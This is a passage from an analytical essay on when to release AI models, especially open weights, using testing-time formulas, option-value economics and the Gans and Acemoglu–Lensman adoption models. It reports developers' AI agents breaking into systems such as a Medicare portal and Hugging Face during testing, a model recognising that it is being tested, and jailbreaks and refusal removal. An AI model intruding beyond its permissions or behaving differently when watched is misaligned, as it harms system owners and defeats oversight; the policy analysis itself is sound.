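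Hugging Face noticed the attack itself within days. The Australian agency and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they depended on the developer to tell them. A developer that uses the exposure formula for intrusions should therefore count the days until the system's owner can act, because stopping the agent doesn't close the hole it used.

The harm from the Medicare breach was slight by the tests above. The portal held only statistics on the use of healthcare, with no individual medical histories or bank details, as the defence minister, Richard Marles, explained. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and complained about the late warning.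 His complaint is fair even though the files were minor, because the hole was still open 88 days after the agent found it, and a criminal could have used it in the meantime.

These intrusions all happened while developers were testing models or using them internally, not while customers were using a finished product. Some involved models that the developers never meant to release. So testing, which is supposed to lower the risk of a release, can itself cause irreversible harm. Anthropic now wants test environments to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in. Until they do, testing for longer also leaves more time for something to get out.

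### What holding back can cost

Withholding a model can also cause losses that nobody can undo, and the exposure formula applies to them too. Suppose a model that reads chest scans would prevent two deaths a day. If its developer spends 90 more days on testing, 180 people die whom the model would have saved. Those deaths are as final as any the model might have caused, but they are harder to see. A family can blame a model for bad advice, but will probably never find out that a relative would have lived had a model been available. This gives developers and regulators a reason to err on the side of delay, although companies also have a financial reason to release sooner.

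Sunstein gives this objection a lot of weight. He writes that people are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks of their own. American judges faced the same problem when they still presumed that environmental harm was irreparable. They made an exception where an injunction would itself do irreparable damage, for example by closing a logging road needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread.

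A regulator that forbade every step with some risk of irreversible harm would also have to forbid delay, because delay can carry such risks too. This is the problem behind the title of Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, argues that always avoiding the worst case when nobody can put a probability on it runs into serious trouble if doing so imposes high costs, creates uncertain new risks or eliminates large benefits, including possible "miracles".

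Security holes are a difficult case because the same model can help people repair them and exploit them. If a developer holds back a model that is good at finding flaws, some flaws will stay open longer, and releasing the model later will not undo thefts that criminals have committed through them. Models can also help after an attack. Hugging Face analysed the break-in in hours instead of days using the open-weight model it fell back on. Attackers also gain something from open models, and how much defenders gain overall is a separate question.

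Another argument for open release is that it could limit market power. If only a few companies offer the strongest models, customers build their software around them, and small rivals close before they have anything comparable to sell. A competition authority can act against the dominant companies later, but that takes years, and it can't easily reassemble a firm whose engineers have gone elsewhere. Market power also reinforces itself, since more customers bring in more money for the next model. This harm is probably very hard to reverse rather than irreversible, and nobody can say at what point it would become permanent. But it could affect a whole industry, and a few months' delay is much easier to bear for a large company than for a small firm waiting for the weights.

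Sunstein also warns that keeping options open can hurt the poorest people most. While a diagnostic model is in testing, someone with no doctor may lose far more than someone with a good hospital nearby. He adds that people sometimes want to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Publishing weights is such a commitment, because the developer can no longer raise the price of those copies or take them away. A clinic in a poor district may value that assurance more than the ability to receive later fixes.

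Everyone may start to claim irreversible harm. Since *Trump v. CASA* in 2025, the US Supreme Court has accepted that the government suffers irreparable harm whenever a district court blocks one of its actions. *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"* (Yaradi, 2026) criticises this trend. If the side under restraint always suffers irreparable harm, the phrase does little to help a judge choose between the sides. The same would happen if AI companies could claim irreversible harm from every postponed launch. Lost sales during a delay are an ordinary financial loss, but deaths that a model would have prevented are not, so the harms of withholding a model should go through the same three tests as the harms of releasing it.

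Waiting and publishing still differ in that the losses from waiting stop growing on the day of release, while the losses from publication can continue. This favours a short wait if the developer expects to learn something from it, but not an indefinite one. If the developer withholds the chest-scan model for five years, 3,650 people die whom it would have saved.

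## How long to test when faults cannot be fixed later

A developer that can't fix a model later has to decide when to stop testing it. Economists and software engineers have studied this decision for decades, mostly for programs that their makers can patch. For those programs, they often conclude that the maker should release early.

### The case for selling first

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First Fix Later*, model a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. A patch costs the firm about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a hundred million, because copies are almost free. A firm with a large market therefore gains by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later. A car maker that sells cars with faulty brakes has to repair each one, so its repair costs grow with its sales. In the model, market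 size has no effect on the quality of physical goods.

Early release can also be good for users. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. The likely reason is that customers gain more from early use than the monopolist can charge them for. The 2003 version adds a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product then releases it with more bugs at first than a monopolist would, but its customers get it sooner and receive better support.

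The argument is much weaker when customers don't install the patches. August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, blame this partly on customers' weak incentives to update. In 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, did billions of dollars of damage, although Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. A similar attack that year, NotPetya, cost the shipping company Maersk between $200 million and $300 million.

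Early release can also hurt people who get nothing from it. In *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, August and Niculescu (2013) count the attacks and poor performance that users suffer before a fix, and the goodwill that the firm loses as a result. Fear of losing customers gives a firm some reason to be careful, but a person shown in a fake nude picture need not be a customer of the company that published the image model. *Patching the Cloud* notes that a vendor that runs software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. The publisher of an open-weight model probably bears even less, so the cheapest choice for the publisher may be far from the cheapest for everyone.

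### Calculating the best time to stop

Kazuhira Okumoto and Amrit Goel published the standard formula for testing time in 1980. They assume that a program starts with a certain number of faults, *a*, and that testers find a steady share of the remaining faults each week. The discovery rate, *b*, measures that share. If *b* is 0.1, testers find roughly a tenth of the remaining faults every week. After *T* weeks, the number left is

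faults left = a × e^(−bT)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. Each week of testing costs *k*, and each fault that escapes costs *c* more than it would have cost to fix during testing. The total to minimise is

cost = kT + c × a × e^(−bT)

Testing for another week is worthwhile as long as the faults it catches would have cost more than *k*. The developer should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

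best T = (1/b) × ln(abc/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The original version counts only the faults that would come to light during the product's life, but this doesn't change the best time to stop.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, *b* is 0.1, and a week of testing costs 10,000 euros. If the release is patchable and each fault that escapes testing costs an extra 10,000 euros, the developer should test for about 23 weeks and release with 10 faults left. By then testers are finding about one fault a week, so another week of testing would cost about as much as it saves.

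If the developer publishes the weights and each escaped fault does 83 times as much damage, as in the earlier example of a fault that lasts five years, the cost per fault rises to 830,000 euros. The best testing time is then about 67 weeks, which leaves 0.12 faults on average, or a roughly one in nine chance that any fault remains.

| Case | Best testing time | Faults left on average |
|---|---|---|
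| Patchable release, each escaped fault costs 10,000 euros | 23 weeks | 10 |
| Unpatchable, but use of the model halves every year (23 times the damage) | 54 weeks | 0.43 |
| Unpatchable, with constant use for five years (83 times the damage) | 67 weeks | 0.12 |
| The same, but each week of delay costs ten times as much | 44 weeks | 1.2 |
| The same as the 67-week case, but testers find faults half as fast | 121 weeks | 0.24 |

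The damage per fault grows 83-fold, but the testing time only triples, because each week of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining faults. The number left halves about every seven weeks. If the damage per fault doubles, seven more weeks of testing therefore bring the expected loss back to where it was. A tenfold increase justifies 23 more weeks. The expected loss from escaped faults is 100,000 euros in both the 23-week and the 67-week case.

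Testing for too short or too long a time is expensive. A developer that tested the unpatchable release for 23 weeks would save 440,000 euros on testing but expect 8.3 million euros of damage. One that tested the patchable release for 67 weeks would pay about twice as much as necessary.

*k* should include the losses from delay as well as the testers' wages. If a model that reads chest scans would save lives, the loss from each week of waiting is far greater than the wages, so the best testing time is shorter. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes the two extremes. The best plan is not to test when testing is very expensive or delay causes very large losses, and never to use the system when the losses from escaped faults are very large compared with its usefulness. For example, a developer that needs 67 weeks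 to test a model that will be obsolete in 60 should not publish the weights.

In practice nobody knows *a* and *b*. Testers have to estimate them from the faults found so far, so they may stop too early. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, replayed the records of a software project whose testers had found 397 faults. At regular intervals, they recalculated the best release time using only the faults known by then. At 30,500 units of testing time, the best release time by the formula had already come. The lowest-cost release time was actually 79,397 units, and releasing at 30,500 would have cost 21% more.

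That result covers one project, and the calculation treats the 397 known faults as the only ones. Delaying the release for 20 more checks cut the excess cost to about 5%, and waiting until 51,000 cut it to 0.3%. The developer of an unpatchable model has more reason to wait, since each fault it misses does more harm. It will also get very little feedback near the end of testing. In the 67-week example, testers find only about one fault in the last 23 weeks, and a developer can easily mistake this for proof that no faults remain.

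### When faults run out more slowly

The logarithm depends on testers finding a steady share of the remaining faults. In large programs they often don't, because they find the easy faults first. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson explains in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that, under certain assumptions, the failure rate is inversely proportional to testing time, so twice as much testing only halves it. A large system that should run for 100,000 hours between failures then needs at least 100,000 hours of testing, which takes more than 11 years on one machine or six weeks on a hundred.

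If the expected damage is proportional to *c*/*T*, the best testing time grows with the square root of the damage per fault instead of its logarithm. An 83-fold increase in damage per fault then requires about nine times as much testing. If the patchable release still needed 23 weeks, the unpatchable one would need about 210 weeks, or four years. Most AI models are probably obsolete by then, so it would make more sense to keep the model hosted or to test it much faster.

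In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found little evidence that software vulnerabilities become scarcer as people find them. He could not rule out from his data that people keep finding them at a constant rate for long periods. If so, a few more months of testing may barely reduce the number left for attackers.

A developer can test faster by using more machines, but the gains are limited. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, studied automated tools that run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But to find each additional bug within 24 hours, the tester might need to double the number of machines. At that rate, ten more bugs would take about a thousand times as many machines.

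Better tools can help more than extra machines. Claude flagged 112 possible bugs when Anthropic had it examine the Firefox browser's code. Engineers confirmed 22 as real vulnerabilities, two of them exploitable, according to Security Boulevard's *112 or 22 to 2* (2026). But tools also improve after a release, so an attacker can use next year's tools on this year's open-weight model when its developer can't repair the copies already downloaded.

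Anderson's paper also contains an argument for openness. He shows that under ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally in finding its weaknesses. The result depends on someone fixing each fault as soon as anyone finds it. That condition can hold for open-source software with active maintainers and users who install updates. It often fails for open weights because repairs don't reach every copy.

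### Where AI does not fit the formula

Developers can usually remove a bug without making the program less useful, but many capabilities that people misuse aren't bugs. The chemistry that helps a doctor treat a poisoning can also help a poisoner. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but people who have the weights can remove the refusals. Testing therefore doesn't reduce the number of faults that allow this kind of misuse.

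Testing still shows the developer how capable the model is. The developer can stop once that measurement is precise enough to decide whether to publish, which may take weeks rather than a year. Running the same tests for another six months would delay the release without making it safer.

Finding one misuse can also make others easier to find. Anderson describes the security chips that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. For about 20 years, few outsiders paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people quickly found many more, and the chips lost most of their value as protection. Similarly, a trick that gets a language model to answer one forbidden question often works on others. So a developer that has found no way past its safeguards can't assume that few exist, or that people will discover them one at a time.

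Some harms are so rare that they are likely to appear only when a great many people use a model. If a fault harms one user in ten million each week, a developer with 1,000 testers would have to wait 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years, to expect a single case. Simulated conversations can increase the number of trials, but only for situations that someone has thought to simulate. Other harms come from widespread use itself, such as when thousands of programmers copy the same insecure code from one assistant.

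An AI system can also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told testers it thought they were testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. Developers can cause a similar problem by training a model on the tests it will later take. In both cases the developer sees fewer faults than the model has.

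Suppose testers can never find five of the 100 faults in the example. The best testing time stays at about 67 weeks, because the formula depends on the faults that testers can find. But about five faults escape instead of 0.12, and the expected damage rises from 100,000 euros to more than 4 million. Longer testing doesn't reduce this figure, so the developer needs a different kind of test, or a form of release in which each escaped fault does less damage.

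### Chips and mathematical proof

Chip makers have long faced this problem because they can't change a circuit once they have sold it. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers wrongly. Intel had left some entries out of a table the chip used for division. Most customers would never have noticed the fault, which *Byte* magazine estimated would affect about one in nine billion random divisions.

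Intel at first offered to replace the chip only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After an outcry, it offered a replacement to anyone who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. So *c* can also include the cost of losing customers' trust, which forced Intel to pay for a fault that did most of them no harm.

Testing every division is impossible. The number format that most scientific programs use allows about 2 × 10^31 pairs of leading digits, and a machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need hundreds of trillions of years. Intel therefore made much more use of formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets an exact specification for every input. While designing the Pentium 4, engineers used proofs to find two arithmetic errors that they thought testing could easily have missed. For the Core i7, released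 in 2008, they spent some 20 person-years proving the correctness of the part that carries out the chip's calculations, and they stopped using conventional coverage testing for that part.

Checking takes up to 70% of design and development time in most large electronics projects, and faults still get through. In 1997 people discovered that a single malformed instruction could freeze a Pentium until someone restarted the computer. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that steal data by timing a processor's operations. The processors calculated correctly, but their specifications didn't forbid leaks through timing.

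Intel also made its chips easier to correct. Starting with the Pentium Pro in 1995, it could change some of a processor's internal instructions with a software update. In 2024 Intel found that excessive voltage was causing crashes in some of its desktop processors, and it published an update to prevent the voltage problem. But the update couldn't repair chips that were already damaged, so Intel extended their warranty by two years.

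AI developers can prove that some of the software around a model, such as the code that controls who may use it, meets its specification. They can't yet prove that a large language model won't help a criminal, partly because nobody can write an exact specification of "help a criminal". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's point about incomplete contracts applies here, since engineers can only prove properties they can specify.

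### Programs that nobody can change

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Once one is deployed on a network such as Ethereum, nobody can edit its code, and it may control a lot of money. In 2016 The DAO, an investment fund run as a smart contract, raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. That June an attacker took more than $50 million worth. The contract sent out money before it recorded the withdrawal, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly.

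The fund's developers had learned of this type of weakness days earlier and had announced that the money was safe. They had proposed a corrected version but couldn't install it without a vote of the investors. The contract's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether right away, and in July most of Ethereum's users switched to a version of the ledger that returned it. A minority kept the old ledger, which still runs as Ethereum Classic. This worked because the ether had value only on a ledger that people agreed to share. An open-weight model runs on a private computer whether or not anyone else agrees, so its developer has no equivalent remedy.

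Teams that write smart contracts now commonly pay outside firms tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to audit the code, and some offer rewards of a million dollars or more to anyone who reports a serious flaw. Teams also use proofs to check their contracts. Before Ethereum launched its current system, a verification company proved that the contract that takes users' deposits was correct. In the process, the company found several critical problems, some caused by the tool that translated the code into a form Ethereum could run.

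Large losses still occur. In November 2025 thieves took more than $100 million from the trading system Balancer by exploiting a rounding error, although several firms had audited the code over the years. A hurried replacement can also be worse than the original. In July 2017 thieves exploited a flaw in wallets made by the company Parity, which then deployed a corrected version of the shared code. That November a user destroyed the corrected code, apparently by accident, which froze more than 500,000 ether. Ethereum's users did not change the ledger this time, and the owners have never recovered the money.

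Many teams have responded by making their contracts patchable. Users send their requests to a small permanent program, which passes them to a second program that an administrator can replace. This lets the team fix faults, but whoever can replace the second program controls the money. In February 2025 thieves tricked staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit into approving a replacement of this kind, and used it to take about $1.5 billion. The host of an AI model has a similar weakness, because an intruder who takes over its update system can change the model for every customer at once.

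## When to release in order to learn

Some faults appear only when many people use a model, so testing before release can't find them. That is a reason to release early and learn from what happens. But a developer that has published the weights can do little with what it learns. Economists have worked out how to weigh these considerations, first for forests and roads and more recently for AI.

### What an irreversible step costs

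The idea of option value goes back to two papers from 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher asked whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how highly people will value it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

Suppose such a road is worth 10 million francs, and the forest it would destroy is worth either 4 million or 14 million, with equal chances. The forest is worth 9 million on average, so building now gains 1 million on average. But if the planner could learn the forest's value by waiting a year, they could build only if it is worth 4 million. That gains 6 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or 3 million on average. The option value of waiting is the extra 2 million, so building now makes sense only if the year's delay costs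 more than that.

The benefits of an irreversible act therefore have to outweigh both what it destroys and the value of the choice it takes away. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher's result doesn't assume risk aversion either, so even someone who cares only about average outcomes should count option value.

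According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails when people care a great deal about keeping their standard of living steady over time. This exception probably matters little for a single AI release, which is small compared with a whole economy.

The road example also assumes that the planner will learn the forest's value whether or not anyone builds the road. Economists disagree about whether this assumption holds for AI.

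### A model of learning by use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks that many potential harms from AI don't justify delaying its adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) responds to calls for a pause in AI development by setting out a simple case in which people learn about harm only by using the technology.

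In each of two periods, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses the scale of use, *x*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Full use brings a benefit *b* per period. If the system is harmful, full use also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so the planner would not knowingly use a harmful system. At the start, the planner thinks the system is harmful with probability *m*. The second period counts a little less than the first, by a discount factor *s*.

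If the system is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals the scale of use, which runs from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). If the system is used and no harm comes to light, the planner becomes more confident that it is safe.

In the examples below, *b* is 1, *d* is 10 and *s* is 0.9. A safe system at full scale gains 1 per period, and a harmful one loses 9. A planner who could never learn anything should release when the benefit exceeds the average damage, which is when *m* is below 10%.

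### If the planner can reverse the release

Suppose the planner can withdraw the system after the first period. A full release is then worth

b − md + s(1 − m)b

The first two terms are the benefit and the average damage in the first period. The last term is the second period, in which the planner has withdrawn the system if it is harmful and kept it if it is safe, which has probability 1 − *m*. The total is positive when

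m < (1 + s)b / (d + sb)

With the example's numbers, this is 1.9/10.9, or about 17.4%. So a planner should sometimes release a reversible system even when it expects to lose in the first period. At *m* = 15%, the first period loses 0.5 on average, but the second gains 0.77 because by then the planner knows whether the system is safe.

A half-scale trial would do worse here. At 15% it loses 0.25 in the first period and reveals a harmful system only half the time. The second period is then worth only 0.16, so the trial loses 0.09 overall. Gans shows that for a reversible system the best choice is always to release fully or not at all.

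This depends heavily on full use revealing every harmful system. If use reveals only half of them, the same release at 15% loses 0.34. Use has to reveal at least 78% of them for the planner to break even. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI didn't record this until August, so developers shouldn't assume they will learn of a harm just because it has happened.

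### If the planner cannot

Now suppose the planner can expand the system after the first period but never shrink it. A full release then runs for both periods whatever happens, and is worth

(1 + s)(b − md)

A full reversible release is worth *s* × *m* × (*d* − *b*) more than this. The difference is the option value of being able to withdraw, which is the chance that the system is harmful times the net damage that withdrawal would prevent, discounted because it comes later. At *m* = 10%, this option value is 0.81, the entire value of the reversible release.

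A full irreversible release still gains something on average whenever *m* is below 10%. But the planner might gain more by starting smaller. Consider holding back a small slice of the release for one period. Per unit, the slice would have gained b − md in that period. If the system turns out to be harmful, however, the planner will be glad not to be stuck with it, and this is worth s × m × (d − b). Releasing everything at once is therefore best only if

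b − md > sm(d − b)

which rearranges to

m < b / ((1 + s)d − sb)

With the example's numbers this is 1/18.1, or about 5.5%. Above that, the best starting scale is

x = 1/2 + (b − md) / (2sm(d − b))

At *m* = 10% the second term is zero, so the planner starts at half scale and breaks even in the first period. In 95 cases out of 100 no harm comes to light. The chance that the system is harmful then drops to 5.3%, so the planner expands to full scale and gains 0.47 on average. In the other five cases harm does come to light, and the planner is stuck with half-scale use of a harmful system, which loses 4.5. The average gain across all 100 cases is 0.225, or about 0.20 after discounting.

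| Chance that the system is harmful | Full release, reversible | Full release, irreversible | Best smaller start, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.46 | 1.14 | None beats full release |
| 7% | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.60, at 76% scale |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.20, at 50% scale |
| 13% | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.14, at 36% scale |
| 15% | 0.27 | −0.95 | None worth making |

At 4%, the planner should fully release both the reversible and the irreversible system. At 10%, the planner should still fully release the reversible system but start the irreversible one at half scale. At 15%, the planner should release only the reversible system.

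The cutoffs here differ from those in the January 2024 draft because that draft contains some errors. For reversible releases, the draft prints d − sb in the denominator, although the payoff in its proof gives d + sb. The printed version would put the cutoff at about 21% instead of 17.4%, and a planner who followed it at 19% would lose 0.17 on average. For irreversible releases, the draft recommends a partial start up to about 14%. That cutoff ensures only that the planner would want to expand if no harm appeared, not that a partial start is better than never releasing the system, which is worth zero. Adding that second condition lowers the limit to about 12%, which is why the 13% row shows a loss. The draft's formula for the best starting scale is also misprinted, since it doesn't match the marginal return that Gans gives later.

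None of this overturns his main argument. The version published in *Economic Policy* under nearly the same title (Gans, 2025) still concludes in its abstract that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

For irreversible systems, the chance to learn leads optimists to release less, in case they discover harm, and pessimists to release more, to find out whether there is any. Without that chance, an optimist at 7% would release everything and a pessimist at 11% would release nothing. If use reveals harm, the best starting scale is 76% for the optimist and 44% for the pessimist.

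### Weights have no half-scale

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and the option in the table's last column isn't available for them. A developer can't limit how many people use a file that anyone can copy, so it can't release weights partially, and *x* is either 0 or 1. Restricting downloads to approved applicants doesn't solve this. Meta tried it with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week.

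So a developer that wants a trial has to run it while the model is still hosted. Suppose it hosts the model for one period and publishes the weights only if no harm appears. If hosted use brings the same benefit as open weights and reveals the same harms, this plan is worth as much as a full reversible release. At *m* = 4%, it is worth 1.46, compared with 1.14 for publishing the weights immediately.

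Hosting a model first loses some of its benefit, though, because some people need the weights themselves. A hospital that can't send records outside its building, for example, can't use a hosted model to process them. By the formula above, hosting first is better as long as the benefit lost in the first period is less than s × m × (d − b). At 4%, a hosted trial has to provide at least 68% of the benefit that open weights would have brought, and at 1% it has to provide at least 92%. A developer should therefore publish the weights straight away if the model is very likely safe and its users really do need their own copies.

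The example also covers only two periods. In practice, a developer that publishes in the second year gives up choices in the third, so the case for waiting is somewhat stronger than it is in the example.

The more serious difficulty is that the hosted trial has to reveal the harms altered copies would cause. Gans doesn't distinguish between hosted use and altered copies, but his way of updating beliefs can show what happens when a trial reveals only some of the harm. Suppose the chance that publication would prove harmful is 15%, and that publishing for the remaining period breaks even when that chance is 10%.

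| Share of harmful cases that a hosted trial would reveal | Chance of harm after a trial without incident | Publish? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | Yes |
| Half | 8.1% | Yes |
| One in ten | 13.7% | No |
| None | 15% | No |

An uneventful year of hosting is good evidence about faults that the hosted model and its copies share, such as flattery, invented facts and insecure code, but poor evidence about what people could do after removing the model's refusals. The host sees people attempt forbidden things but not how far they would have got without the refusals. Criminals may also avoid a service that keeps records and bans accounts. For these harms the trial is probably closer to the one-in-ten row than the half row, and a developer could run it for years without learning much more.

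Z.AI's decision to offer GLM-5.3 as a hosted service before releasing the weights fits this reasoning if its safety evaluations covered the altered model as well as the hosted one.

### If time alone teaches

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume the opposite, that society learns about the risk of a new technology as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. They recommend adopting the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

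Acemoglu and Lensman (2023, working-paper version) model an economy with many sectors that all use an old technology and can switch to a new one. The new technology is better and improves faster, but it may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. In their example, schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less.

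A sector should switch when

extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of getting stuck × loss from being stuck

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a later one. Sectors therefore switch to AI in order of how much they could lose, starting with those that could lose the least, and the last ones wait until the danger has nearly passed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the new technology produces 20% more than the old one and grows by 3% a year instead of 2%, and that the discount rate is 5%. There is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after two years on average, and each sector using the technology then has an even chance of being stuck with it. By the paper's formula, no sector should switch in the first two years. After four years, a sector can switch if the yearly damage would be 1.5 times its output. After eight years,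 a sector can switch even if the damage would be 9.5 times its output, because if no disaster has happened by then, the chance that one is coming is about 0.2%.

A more promising technology should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and most of its benefits come far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller part of them. If the new technology in the example grew by 4% a year, only sectors with damage of up to about 6.5 times output would have switched after eight years. Companies left to themselves tend to adopt faster than this pace because they bear only part of the damage.

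The result here depends mostly on the assumption about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose it mostly for simplicity, but they also defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses of a technology before its full rollout. Gans calls this "lab learning" and includes it in his own two-period model for comparison.

In the 10% example, suppose waiting one period would reveal a harmful system half the time. Waiting is then worth about 0.41, twice as much as the half-scale irreversible start. Both have the same chance of revealing the harm, but the planner who waits hasn't released anything irreversibly. The two are worth the same if waiting has a one in four chance of revealing the harm. Below that, the half-scale start is better, and waiting is worth nothing if the planner can't learn anything from it.

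For a reversible system, waiting has no such advantage. Even perfect laboratory testing would only match the 0.81 that the planner gets from full release. At these odds, a developer would need another reason to delay a hosted model, such as harm that would continue after the model is withdrawn.

### If both use and time teach

It seems likely that people learn about AI both from wider use and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyzes a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The company learns more as the scale grows and as time passes. Some side effects show only after enough time, however many people use the technology.

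The company's interests also differ from society's. It may suffer less from the harm than other people do, or gain more from success. It may also know things the regulator doesn't. The regulator could use taxes, a fixed limit on scale or a more complicated rule, but it has to choose without knowing how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result. The regulator caps scale in each period and adjusts the cap as news arrives. It bases the cap on how fast it would scale the technology itself, using only what it knows. The company may go more slowly.

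This works because some companies hold back voluntarily. Suppose a company bears only half the damage in Gans's example, so *d* is 5 for the company and 10 for society. At *m* = 10%, the company wants to release at full scale, and the cap limits it to half. Now suppose the company privately knows that the chance of harm is really 30%. It would lose by releasing at all, even though it bears only half the damage, so it stays below the cap. Society would lose even more from a release, so the regulator benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to discover it.

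They also show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator will still want to keep later. This matters because companies that expect the regulator to drop a tough rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient will plan for that.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so other rules might do better in a particular case. The proof also assumes that nobody can reduce scale, which is too strict for a hosted model. At *m* = 15%, a cap based on that assumption would block the release, although a release that the host could withdraw would be worth 0.27. A regulator that applied one cap to both hosted and open models would miss some chances to learn at little risk.

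For open weights the assumption is about right. Nobody can hold the use of published weights to a fifth or a half of full scale, so a developer can comply with the cap only by waiting to publish until the cap reaches full scale. A speed limit would in effect let the developer increase use of the hosted model step by step and publish the weights at the end. A later section covers how developers set such steps in practice.

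Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In the paper's June 2026 version, they write that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature with hindsight, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. News like this ought to change the cap, though one incident doesn't show that the 2023 letter was right.

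### What else a delay can buy

People can also use a delay to reduce the damage by writing laws, developing vaccines or repairing weak software. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time but is harder to make safe at larger scales.

In Gans's example, halving the damage from 10 to 5 raises the cutoff for a full reversible release from 17% to 32%, and for a full irreversible release from 5.5% to 11.6%. Preparations that reduce the damage also reduce how much a planner gains from learning about a reversible system, since an early warning would prevent less damage. A country with good defences against AI-written scams, for example, has less need for an early experiment to find out how bad the scams would be.

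Delaying the release of an open-weight model can be useful even if nobody expects to learn anything from the delay, because others can use the time to prepare. A few months may let software makers fix the security holes that the model can find. But the developer should name the preparations and check that someone is making them, because a delay in which nobody learns or prepares only keeps the model's benefits from the public.

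### Matching the assumption to the harm

Gans says that learning in the lab works when a product behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test. It works fairly well for drugs, building materials and most physical products. Learning in the lab works much less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology, because a laboratory can measure direct effects but not the effects after people adjust.

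His example is education. A short trial might find that students lose motivation when a chatbot can do their homework, and a cautious school would ban it. But over several years the tool might give those students new ways to learn, which the trial wouldn't show. A trial can also miss harms, as when a social media algorithm looks harmless over a few weeks but changes people's behaviour more broadly once millions use it. The summary of *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy adds misinformation and worker replacement to the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

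| Kind of harm | What reveals it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, bad advice, repeated coding errors | Mostly use | Release early as a hosted model and watch closely |
| Lost skills, dependence on chatbots, effects on jobs | Use and time together | Host, and expand slowly enough for the effects to appear |
| Help with weapons or serious hacking | Tests, since use reveals it only when someone succeeds | Hold back until the tests are done |
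| Misuse of copies with their safeguards removed | Neither hosted use nor waiting is reliable | Alter the model and test it before publishing |

GPT-4o's flattery belongs in the first row because people using the model exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. Gans's argument is strongest in cases like this, where the harm to each user was mostly small and the company could restore the old model.

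The case for releasing in order to learn is weakest for weapons. His calculation counts damage period by period, so withdrawing a harmful system after the first period always prevents some damage. But if the harm is a single epidemic, withdrawal may save nobody. The cutoffs also shrink as the damage grows. With *d* at 1,000 instead of 10, a full reversible release makes sense only if the chance of harm is below about 0.19%, and a full irreversible one only below about 0.05%. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to tell 0.1% from 0.3%. A developer in this position should learn from controlled tests and delay the release as long as the tests are still likely to change its decision.

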